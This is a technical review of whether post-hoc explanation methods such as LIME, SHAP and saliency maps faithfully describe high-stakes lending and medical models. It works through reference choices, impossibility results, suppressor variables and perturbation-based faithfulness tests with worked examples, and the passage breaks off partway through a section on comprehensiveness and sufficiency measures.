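# Faithfulness and domain knowledge in post-hoc explanations of high-stakes automated decisions

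## What a post-hoc explanation is and what makes it faithful

Banks, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, a patient to have a disease or a defendant to reoffend. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how they turn inputs into outputs, either because the models are too complex or because their owners keep them secret. A post-hoc explanation is an account of such a model's output produced after the model is built, either with a separate procedure or by asking the model itself. The best-known procedures, LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, are general-purpose tools. The same SHAP code can process a loan application or a set of blood tests, with no built-in knowledge of lending or medicine.

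A post-hoc explanation can describe the model accurately but be wrong about the world, or match what experts believe but misdescribe the model. These two failures are easy to confuse, even when the model is very simple.

### What "the reason" for a refusal could mean

Suppose a lender computes a risk score by adding 0.05 for every percentage point of an applicant's debt ratio (the share of income that goes to debt) and 1 for every missed payment. The lender accepts anyone who scores 2.5 or less. An applicant with a debt ratio of 60% and two missed payments scores 3 + 2 = 5, so the lender refuses. This model is simple enough that anyone can check an explanation of it by hand.

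A US lender that refuses an applicant credit or worsens the terms must send an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually scored. But "reason" can still mean several things. An applicant who asks which figure raised the score, or what would have had to be different to get approved, is asking about the model. Whether people with missed payments really default more often is a question about the world, which even a perfect account of the model would not answer. An applicant who thinks the refusal was unfair is asking for a third kind of reason, a justification.

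Post-hoc methods address questions about the model. Many of them produce a feature attribution, which assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Others produce a rationale, which is a part of the input (such as some sentences or factors) presented as the basis of the output. People often turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping the few features with the highest numbers.

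### How LIME, SHAP and saliency maps work

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the thought that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of any one case. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the case in units that a person can read. For a text these are the presence or absence of each word; for an image, of each "super-pixel", a contiguous patch of similar pixels. The model may work with quite different features inside.
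2. Make many altered copies of the case by switching off random selections of the units, that is, by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. The weight is $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets how far the neighbourhood reaches.
5. Fit a linear model with only a handful of features to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

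"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, gives an example in which a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

Ribeiro and colleagues aimed only at local fidelity, meaning agreement with the model near the case in question, because an explanation that is faithful everywhere would usually have to be a complete description of the model. They conceded that the units of an explanation may be unable to express what the model does. For example, no list of patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". They also conceded that a model may be so non-linear, even close to the case, that no linear fit works, although a user can measure the fit on the sampled copies. They thought the weights made the method fairly robust to noise from the random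 sampling. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, finds sources of uncertainty in LIME's fitting that users should not overlook.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players. One starts from the output that one would expect without knowing anything about the case, reveals the features one at a time, and notes how far the expected output moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which features came earlier, so SHAP averages each feature's step over all possible orders. In symbols, the contribution of feature $i$ is

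$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the full set of features, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when one knows only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The contributions always add up to the difference between the actual output and the starting value. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among attributions of this additive form, no other rule has that property together with two others: a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so as to depend on it more. The number of groups $S$ doubles with every added feature, so for larger models the software estimates the average from samples or with a regression much like LIME's.

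Averaging over orders is a choice about how to share credit, and it affects which reasons an applicant is given. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, imagine a model in which a short credit history and heavy use of credit lines raise an applicant's risk by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 by itself and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Whichever of the two interacting factors comes first in an order adds nothing and the other adds 4, so each averages 2. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore list delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors alone would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. Shanklin and colleagues still do not recommend ranking factors by what correcting each alone would achieve. If a penalty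 applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so that ranking would give credit to neither.

A SHAP explanation also depends on what it means for a feature to be unknown. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows this with a toy model that recommends applicants to a moving company based only on sex, scoring men 1 and women 0. In the imagined pool, 90% of applicants are men, and every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, SHAP as originally defined gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, though the model does not use lifting. Lifting gets credit because learning that an applicant lifts well implies that he is a man, which raises the expected score from 0.9 to 1. A variant called KernelSHAP fills in the unknown features at random from the whole pool, ignoring such correlations, and gives 0.10 to being male and nothing to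 lifting. The original version would mislead an auditor looking for sex discrimination.

Saliency maps are mostly for images. The method in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes the derivative of a neural network's score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel, using one backward pass through the network. The map shows the size of each derivative, or the largest of the three sizes if a pixel has three colour channels. Bright pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most. Because the map drops the sign, a viewer cannot tell whether making a pixel lighter would raise or lower the score.

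A derivative measures sensitivity, not contribution. The loan score's derivative is 0.05 for the debt ratio and 1 for missed payments for every applicant, and a LIME-style linear fit to the raw figures would return the same two weights. Missed payments therefore look twenty times as important as debt. But if the lender records the debt ratio as a fraction instead of a percentage, its derivative becomes 5 and debt looks five times as important as missed payments, although no applicant's score has changed. Pixels avoid this problem because they all share one unit.

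### Counterfactual and written explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the output to change. The refused applicant would have qualified with a debt ratio of 10%, or with 30% and one missed payment, or with 50% and no missed payments. Many such explanations are possible, and some are better than others. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates necessary reasons, which are concise but may not exist, from sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be very numerous. A change in a figure also does not always correspond to something a person can do. The applicant can pay down debt, for example, but cannot undo a missed payment. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) finds that much of the appeal of these explanations depends on assuming that such changes do correspond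 to possible actions.

Language models can write prose explanations of their own or another model's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, consider a text generator trained on human-written explanations. It learns to be convincing, but its text is not guaranteed to describe the computation behind the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also warns that a fluent, coherent and persuasive explanation can still miss the intermediate computations that influenced the output.

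### One refusal, two rankings of the reasons

SHAP and many of its relatives need a reference input, also called the baseline: the case with which they compare the case in question. For a linear score such as the lender's, Lundberg and Lee show that, if one treats the features as independent, the contribution of a feature is its weight times the distance between the applicant's value and the reference value. The order of revealing features makes no difference. Only the reference is left to choose, and two natural choices give these results:

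| Applicant compared with | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average applicant (30%, one missed payment) | 0.05 × (60 − 30) = 1.5 | 1 × (2 − 1) = 1.0 | 2.5 |
| An applicant who just qualified (50%, none) | 0.05 × (60 − 50) = 0.5 | 1 × (2 − 0) = 2.0 | 2.5 |

Debt ranks first when the applicant is compared with the average applicant, but missed payments rank first, by a wide margin, when the comparison is with the applicant who barely qualified. Both explanations are exact, and they explain the same gap, since the two reference applicants have the same score of 2.5. Further study of the model will not show which is right, because they answer different questions. It takes some knowledge of lending to see which question the applicant is asking. Somebody who wants to know why they fell short is probably better served by a comparison with people who qualified.

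US practice allows more than one reference point for explaining a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues report that the official interpretation of Regulation B, the rule behind adverse action notices, gives two example methods for picking reasons. One compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, and the other with the average of those at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the passing score, because the notice should explain why the lender refused the application rather than approved it, and should show applicants where they fell short.

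The effect also appears in models built from real lending data. Merrick and Taly explained why a model for the online lender Lending Club gave a high-income borrower a default risk of 0.28, high enough for refusal. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, recently opened accounts contributed 0.10 to the risk, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. When they compared the borrower only with accepted applicants, these three contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Recently opened accounts still contributed most, at 0.11, but a reader of the first explanation would have thought that credit score and income played no part.

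In *Do not explain without context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) found that the leading factor in an explanation depended on the comparison group. Their model had given a middling score to a customer who later defaulted. Monthly income was the leading factor when they compared this customer with all customers or with those who had repaid, but late payments and use of credit lines mattered more when they compared the customer with other defaulters. They recommend the comparison with other defaulters, which answers a bank's question about why the model had not rated a bad customer as riskier. A refused applicant has no use for that answer, so their recommendation is consistent with the advice to compare refused applicants with successful ones. In the paper's football example, a goalkeeper's reflexes score of 82 raises his estimated market value in comparison with all players but lowers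 it in comparison with the best goalkeepers, which is the comparison an agent would want when looking for what to improve.

Comparing against a large group still requires choosing a reference. Merrick and Taly prove that contributions computed against a group are the average of the contributions against each member, so positive and negative values can cancel. In their model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day contributed only 3 rentals on average to a prediction of 210, even though it was the largest factor in more than 60% of the individual comparisons.

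### Faithfulness, and what it is not

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes how the model behaves. An explanation that a person can read leaves things out, so it will be wrong about the model's behavior for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think it is unproductive to keep using counterexamples to prove that particular methods are unfaithful. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

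An explanation also has to make a definite claim before anyone can check it. "Missed payments" is true if it means that they account for most of the gap between this applicant and one who just qualified, but false if it means that a clean payment record would have brought approval, since a debt ratio of 60% alone gives a score of 3. Shanklin and colleagues argue that attributions and rationales do not by themselves specify which claim they make, which helps explain why researchers have several competing formulas for faithfulness.

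Expert agreement is how closely an explanation matches what people in the field consider relevant. Papers often call it plausibility, though they also use that word for how convincing an explanation is to anyone. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility in this wider sense and notes that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the model is correct or the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. A person who could tell by looking whether an explanation fits the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

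Faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the message headers and almost always in the atheism group. A faithful explanation should reveal that the classifier's reasons were worthless even though its predictions were mostly correct.

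Usefulness is the hardest of these to distinguish from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model works. An experiment that measures only how well people decide cannot detect that the highlights are unfaithful.

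An explanation can therefore be faithful or unfaithful whether or not experts agree with it. The cases below involve a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid bearing on the decision. The shortcut in these cases is the serial number of a loan application. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a similar example from a medical dataset, in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the outcome.

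| | Agrees with experts | Does not agree with experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The model relies on missed payments and the explanation lists missed payments. The lender can check the refusal and defend it. | The model relies on the serial number and the explanation lists the serial number. Experts object, and they have found a real fault. |
| **Not faithful** | The model relies on the serial number and the explanation lists missed payments. Nobody objects and the fault remains. | The model relies on missed payments and the explanation lists the serial number. Experts may throw out a sound model. |

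The bottom-left case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation, does the most damage because nothing prompts anyone to look further. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that it may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

People who read explanations also make errors. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. For example, a loan officer may accept an explanation because it lists the factor he already suspected. Overreliance, also called automation bias, is following a model's output when it is wrong, and it can happen to a reader who had no prior opinion.

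### Where knowledge of the field can enter

Domain grounding is the use of a field's knowledge in an explanation. That knowledge can inform the units of the explanation, the reference input, the causal assumptions and the model itself. A method that leaves it out still relies on assumptions. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey attribution methods and find none that is free of assumptions, since a default applies wherever the user makes no choice. Many implementations of gradient methods, for instance, compare each case with an input of all zeros. In the loan example, this means comparing the applicant with an imaginary one who has no debt and no missed payments, which gives contributions of 3.0 for debt and 2.0 for missed payments.

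The units of an explanation determine what it can express. A radiologist thinks in terms of lobes and lesions and has little use for patches of similar grey. In lending, Shanklin and colleagues describe a procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo that groups related features into factors a lender can communicate to an applicant, so that several measures of credit history count as one reason. Grouping can change how the reasons rank, since three small contributions may add up to a large one.

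Knowledge of the field also helps in choosing the reference input. In the loan example, it helps in picking a comparison that somebody has a reason to care about, though it doesn't make the arithmetic more accurate.

Causal assumptions concern what else changes when one feature changes. An applicant who takes a second job to reduce a debt ratio may also miss more or fewer payments. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) defines a counterfactual explanation only relative to a causal model, which states which variables influence which. If the features do not influence one another, the paper's different notions of counterfactual dependence become equivalent. Attributions are easy to misread as causal. According to Sarpong and Commey, most methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and these are causal effects only under assumptions that authors rarely state. A contribution of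 2.0 from missed payments describes a sum inside the lender's model and does not show that missing payments causes default.

The last place is the model itself. An inherently interpretable model is simple or structured enough that its own computation serves as the explanation, as with the lender's two-term score. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts named by experts, such as the presence of a particular lesion, and then computes its output from them. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against assuming that such designs remove the gap between explanation and model, and would put every model presented as inherently interpretable through the same tests as a post-hoc method. For example, researchers once regarded attention weights, the numbers a language model uses to weigh the words in its input, as inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's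 reasoning.

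## What mathematical results show about explanations computed without domain knowledge

The best-known argument against post-hoc explanation uses no data and almost no mathematics. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made it in 2019, and Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, quote its key sentence before disputing what critics have drawn from it. The argument has four steps:

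1. An explanation is completely faithful only if it matches what the model computes.
2. An explanation that did so would equal the model, and people could discard the model and use the explanation instead.
3. People want explanations of black boxes because they cannot follow the black box itself. A useful explanation must therefore be simpler than the model, so it cannot equal it.
4. Every useful post-hoc explanation is therefore wrong about the model somewhere.

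In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) build this reasoning into their definitions, classing a second model that explains a black box as either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They add that readers will not necessarily know which explanations are wrong. Explanatory models also tend to be less accurate near the decision boundary, where cases are close and people have most reason to ask for an explanation.

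### Whether a partial explanation has to be false

The argument holds if an explanation is a second model that stands in for the first. LIME's linear fit, read this way, is wrong about the model for some inputs. But an explanation can also be a statement about the model. "Each missed payment adds 1 to the score" is true of the lender's model for every applicant, even though it leaves out the debt ratio and so could not replace the model. Step 4 therefore does not follow for explanations that state which part of the model's behaviour they describe.

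LIME and SHAP compute their numbers from the model's own outputs, so it is too strong to claim that any match between a post-hoc explanation and the model's reasoning is a matter of chance. Hatherley and colleagues report that some critics make this claim, which goes further than Rudin's. A more serious difficulty is that good explanations are hard to compute. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs by Bassan, Adolfi and their co-authors that, for most non-trivial models, producing explanations that are both interpretable and faithful to the model's predictions is computationally intractable.

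Hatherley and colleagues concede that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model but argue that they are still useful. They note that doctors rely on explanations from colleagues, which often do not match how those colleagues reached their judgements, and that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. They also cite evidence that explanations help clinicians, and propose combining explanations with information about how a system was designed and how reliable it is. Most of these points support only the claim that explanations are useful, and an unfaithful explanation can be useful too. The exception is an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its inputs, which means they had learned something true about the model.

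Oh defends approximate explanations in science by distinguishing understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it predicts. Oh argues that an approximate explanation can help with the phenomenon if its limits are stated and it leads to hypotheses that researchers then test. A biologist can test a highlighted gene in the laboratory, but a refused borrower has no comparable way to test an explanation. The defence therefore carries over poorly to individual decisions, and Oh does not claim otherwise.

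Afroogh and colleagues would rather stop trying to explain black boxes to their users, because they think an explanation can't be both faithful and simple enough to understand. They propose that domain experts verify and certify a system's outputs instead, much as doctors prescribed acetaminophen for decades on the strength of clinical testing, without fully understanding how it works. They still see a role for technical analysis of models and for inherently interpretable models. Testing of this kind can measure how often a system is right, but it can't provide the reasons a lender refused a particular applicant, which US lenders still have to give.

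### Questions that SHAP can fail to answer

A partial explanation helps only if it is true on the point the reader cares about. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that popular attribution methods can fail on some of the questions people most often use them to answer.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference value. It is linear if, roughly, the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the derivatives of the output along a path from the reference input to the case. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich,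 a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

An example with one feature shows why these methods fail. Suppose a model's risk score for a patient with a cholesterol level of 240 is 2 points higher than for a reference patient with a level of 200. In model A, the score rises steadily by 0.05 per unit. Model B gives the same scores at 200 and 240, but its curve peaks at 235 and then falls. Because the contributions must add up to the difference in scores, cholesterol gets a contribution of 2 in both models. But if the patient asks whether lowering the level to 237 would lower the score, the answer is yes for model A, while for model B the score would rise.

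Anyone who sees only the number 2 has to treat A and B alike. A reader who always answers "yes" is right about A and wrong about B, and one who tosses a coin is right half the time about each. Under any rule, the reader is as likely to say "yes" when the true answer is "no" as when it is "yes", so in this sense the attribution does no better than random guessing. The argument applies to any class of models that contains both A and B, meaning that a model's curve can change shape near the case without changing at the reference. It also holds with more features, because a model can be a sum of such curves.

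Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to describing how a model behaves near a case, to recourse (finding changes that would alter the decision) and to detecting reliance on spurious features. A spurious feature with a contribution of zero may still matter a great deal, because the model's output can change steeply when the feature moves in either direction from its value in the case, yet equal the reference level at that value.

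Several methods avoid the theorem's limits. In a linear model, dividing a contribution by the feature's distance from the reference recovers the feature's weight, which answers the patient's question. The theorem does not apply to a plain gradient, because a gradient is not complete. The gradient directly gives the effect of a very small change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which can outperform more elaborate attributions. For the patient above, this means entering 237 and reading the new score.

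The theorem shows that attribution methods which meet completeness and linearity, as SHAP does, can fail. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise it as saying that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### A faithful explanation with a false clinical reading

An attribution can also answer a question about the model correctly and mislead its reader about the disease. Suppose a blood test is meant to detect a disease that half of the patients have. The disease signal is +1 in a sick patient and −1 in a healthy one. The instrument drifts, adding −3, −1, +1 or +3 to everything it measures in a run, each equally often. The laboratory records two numbers:

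$$x_1=\text{disease signal}+\text{drift},\qquad x_2=\text{drift}$$

Here $x_1$ is the blood marker and $x_2$ is a control reading from the same run. The marker alone determines the diagnosis only for the quarter of patients whose reading is 4 or −4, and the control reading alone gives no information about anyone's health. But the model $x_1-x_2$ removes the drift and diagnoses every patient correctly.

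Both readings average zero, so if the average reading is the reference, each contribution is simply the reading times its weight, which is 1 for the marker and −1 for the control. The same healthy patient gets these explanations on two different days:

| Drift | Marker $x_1$ | Control $x_2$ | Output | Contribution of marker | Contribution of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | +2 | −3 |
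| +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The patient's health and the model's output are the same on both days, but the explanation changes with the instrument. It describes the model's arithmetic exactly, but a doctor who reads it as a medical claim will wrongly conclude that a high control reading is evidence against the disease.

Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It has no association with the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) start from the same two equations but let the noise in the two readings be only partly correlated. The best linear model then gives the suppressor $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times the weight of the informative feature, where $c$ is the correlation of the noise and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are its standard deviations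 in the informative feature and the suppressor. If the marker's noise is twice as large as the control's and the correlation is 0.9, the control's weight is 1.8 times the marker's in magnitude, although the control has no association with the target.

Most common methods attribute importance to the suppressor, $x_2$. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations among them. Testing whether the model performs worse without the feature does not expose the problem either, because the model depends on $x_2$ and does perform worse without it.

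Suppressors in real data are harder to spot than a column labelled "control". Haufe and colleagues imagine a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading, and an attribution method will then assign importance to age. Similarly, a hiring model may give weight to sex to remove sex-related variation from another feature. A large contribution from sex therefore does not by itself show that the model uses sex as information about job performance.

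Readers may wrongly conclude that the suppressor matters for the disease. Or, as *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) warns, a doctor who knows that it does not matter may wrongly distrust a sound model. This second error undermines the use Ribeiro and colleagues proposed for LIME, in which a doctor compares the highlighted symptoms with medical knowledge to decide whether to trust the prediction.

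Replacing the black box with a simple model does not remove the difficulty, because readers can make the same mistake with the weights of a model as simple as $x_1-x_2$. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a linear model unambiguously without knowing how its training data arose. Rudin's preferred remedy, an inherently interpretable model, solves the problem of faithfulness, but the reader still needs to know that $x_2$ is a control reading.

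Haufe and colleagues propose that researchers first find out what the users of an explanation need to know and turn that into a formal problem. Only then should they design a method, analyse it, and test it on data with a known right answer. They offer one formal requirement, the statistical association property, under which any feature a method marks as important must be associated with the target. An older method called Pattern meets this requirement in the blood-test example. It computes each feature's covariance with the model's output, and this covariance is 1 for the marker and 0 for the control.

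This requirement does not suit every question. Haufe and colleagues note that a developer may simply want to know which features the model uses, and for that purpose $x_2$ belongs on the list, because a broken control channel would ruin the test. The requirement can also rule out genuine causes. If a disease occurs when exactly one of two genetic variants is present, and each variant occurs independently in half the population, neither variant alone is associated with the disease. A method that meets the requirement would credit neither, although both matter. Haufe and colleagues call the requirement necessary for the purposes they discuss, which include finding interactions, but this case suggests that it is too strict for that purpose.

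### True to the model or true to the data

The contributions of +2 and −3 in the blood-test example depend on how the calculation treats an unknown feature. To find the expected output when only the marker is known, it kept the patient's marker reading of 2 and filled in control readings from other runs. The four possible control readings give outputs of 5, 3, 1 and −1, which average 2. But a real sample can only produce +1 or −1. The outputs of 5 and 3 come from pairing a marker reading from one run with a control reading from another, which never happens in the laboratory.

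This is the interventional version of the Shapley value, the one that KernelSHAP computes. SHAP as originally defined uses the conditional version. They differ in the value $v(S)$ that SHAP assigns to a group $S$ of known features:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ contains the known values and $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features. Only the conditional version accounts for what the known values imply about the unknown ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions are equal only when the features are independent.

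The healthy patient with a drift of +3 has a marker reading of 2. A sick patient with a drift of +1 would have the same reading, and the two cases are equally likely. In the conditional version, the expected output given the marker alone is therefore 0, the same as with neither reading known. The expected output given the control alone is also 0. Adding the second reading, whichever it is, changes the output to −1, so each reading gets −0.5. This calculation uses no impossible samples, but the control still gets half the credit because it is informative once the marker is known. Haufe and colleagues accordingly list both versions among the methods that credit suppressors.

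*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes the interventional version as true to the model and the conditional version as true to the data, and uses two applications to real data to argue that neither is right in general. Suppose two hospital databases both record a patient's potassium level, so the two columns always agree. One model reads only the first column, another reads only the second, and both give the same output for every real patient. The interventional version gives all the credit to the column that the model reads, while the conditional version splits the credit equally between the columns for both models. An engineer worried about a database failure needs the interventional answer, but a researcher who wants to know what potassium reveals about the disease does not, because it doesn't matter to that question which column the model reads.

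Both versions have a serious fault when some combinations of features are impossible. The interventional version makes the explanation depend on the model's outputs for patients who cannot exist, such as a pregnant man, and nothing in training ensures that those outputs are sensible. Two models that agree on every possible patient can therefore get different explanations. The conditional version avoids such patients but may credit a feature that the model never uses, as it did with lifting in Merrick and Taly's hiring example. It also requires estimates of how all the features vary together, which are difficult to get when there are many. A domain expert can at least say which combinations are impossible and which of the two questions matters, but general-purpose code has neither piece of information.

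*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that one nearly duplicates another, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof rests on the fact that equally good models can rely on different features. In the potassium example, a faithful ranking puts the first column on top for one model and the second column on top for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, and a complete ranking has to place one column above the other, so a ranking that is both stable and complete is unfaithful to one of the models.

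The size of the effect depends on the type of model. For gradient-boosted trees, which are common in lending, the paper derives a formula for the ratio between the contributions of two features with correlation $\rho$. The ratio is $1/(1-\rho^2)$, or about 5 when the correlation is 0.9, though the paper's experiments indicate that the formula needs a correction. A lender that retrains such a model could give the same applicant a different principal reason without any real change in the evidence. Giving up completeness is often sensible here. Treating near-duplicates as one factor, as the grouping procedure from Wells Fargo does, avoids ranking them against each other.

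### Large contributions from features that did not matter

Shapley values can rank features poorly even when the features are independent and the values are calculated exactly. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the model's output whatever the other features are. A set is minimal if removing any value from it would break the guarantee. A feature that belongs to no such set is irrelevant.

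Consider a hospital rule that admits every patient over 75 and admits younger patients only if three tests are all abnormal. A 40-year-old with three abnormal tests is admitted. The three results guarantee admission at any age, and no smaller set does, so the tests are relevant and the patient's age is irrelevant. Suppose that half of all patients are over 75, that each test is abnormal half the time, and that all of these are independent. The Shapley contribution of being under 75 is the average of four steps:

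| Abnormal tests already known | Chance of admission, age unknown | Chance of admission, age known | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9/16 | 1/8 | −7/16 |
| 1 | 5/8 | 1/4 | −3/8 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average is −17/64, or about −0.27. The remaining credit comes to 15/64, or about 0.23, for each test. The score that is largest in absolute value therefore belongs to the only feature that made no difference to the decision. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) reports the same outcome for a decision tree with four features.

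Huang and Marques-Silva also prove that a relevant feature can get a SHAP score of exactly zero, even in an explanation where an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs yes-or-no functions with this combined failure for every even number of features from four upwards. The relevant feature scores zero because every group of features in which it raises the expected output is cancelled out by another in which it lowers that output by the same weighted amount.

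These results show that Shapley values differ from logical relevance, but not that relevance is always the right standard. In the hospital example, learning that a patient is under 75 lowers the expected chance of admission, from 9/16 to 1/8 if nothing else is known, and the Shapley value is an average of such changes. The problem arises when someone takes the value to mean that the patient's age counted against admission in this case. Relevance also has a weakness, because its guarantee must hold for every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur. Huang and Marques-Silva expect Shapley values to mislead decision makers, but that prediction needs evidence from people who read these explanations.

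### How often the bad cases occur

All of these proofs establish that bad cases exist, but not how common they are among the models that banks and hospitals use. With four yes-or-no features there are 65,536 possible yes-or-no functions, and a single bad one is enough to prove that failures exist at that size. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists the distribution of functions with these failures as a subject for further research. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues has the same limit. A rich class contains models whose slope changes sharply very near the case being explained, but training may seldom produce them. For a network that is nearly linear between the reference and the case, SHAP may be quite reliable for questions about small changes.

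Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors occur widely in real datasets, but the literature gives no rate. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* says more cautiously that their effect on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. It recommends that people test an explanation method before using it, on realistic simulated data from their own field where they know which features carry information about the outcome. For the blood test, that would mean simulating instrument drift as well as disease, and only somebody who knows how the instrument behaves would think to include the drift.

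## Tests that change the input and watch the model

If an explanation ranks missed payments first, then changing the missed payments should move the model's output more than changing a lower-ranked feature. Anyone who can run the model can check this. Most tests of faithfulness alter features that the explanation ranks high or low, run the model again and compare the result with what the explanation implies. Nobody has to judge whether the explanation looks sensible, so these tests meet Jacovi and Goldberg's requirement to exclude human judgement.

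The tests often disagree with one another, and a very small model is enough to show why. Suppose a lender computes a score in favour of refusal. The score is 0.5 if either of two credit bureaus reports a default, plus 0.4 if the applicant has high debt. Call the two reports A and B, and the high debt C. One applicant has all three and therefore scores 0.9. With some of the features removed, the scores are:

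| Features left | A, B, C | A, C | B, C | A, B | A | B | C | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

### Removing the reasons, or keeping only the reasons

The simplest tests apply to rationales. Shanklin and colleagues set out eight common measures in one notation, in which $s(x)$ is the model's score for the output that needs explaining. Two of the eight come from a 2020 benchmark for language models by DeYoung and co-authors:

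$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

Here $R$ is the rationale, $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without it, and $x^{R}$ is the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when the rationale is removed. A large drop is good because it means the model depended on the rationale. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept, so a small drop is good because it means the rationale nearly supports the output by itself.

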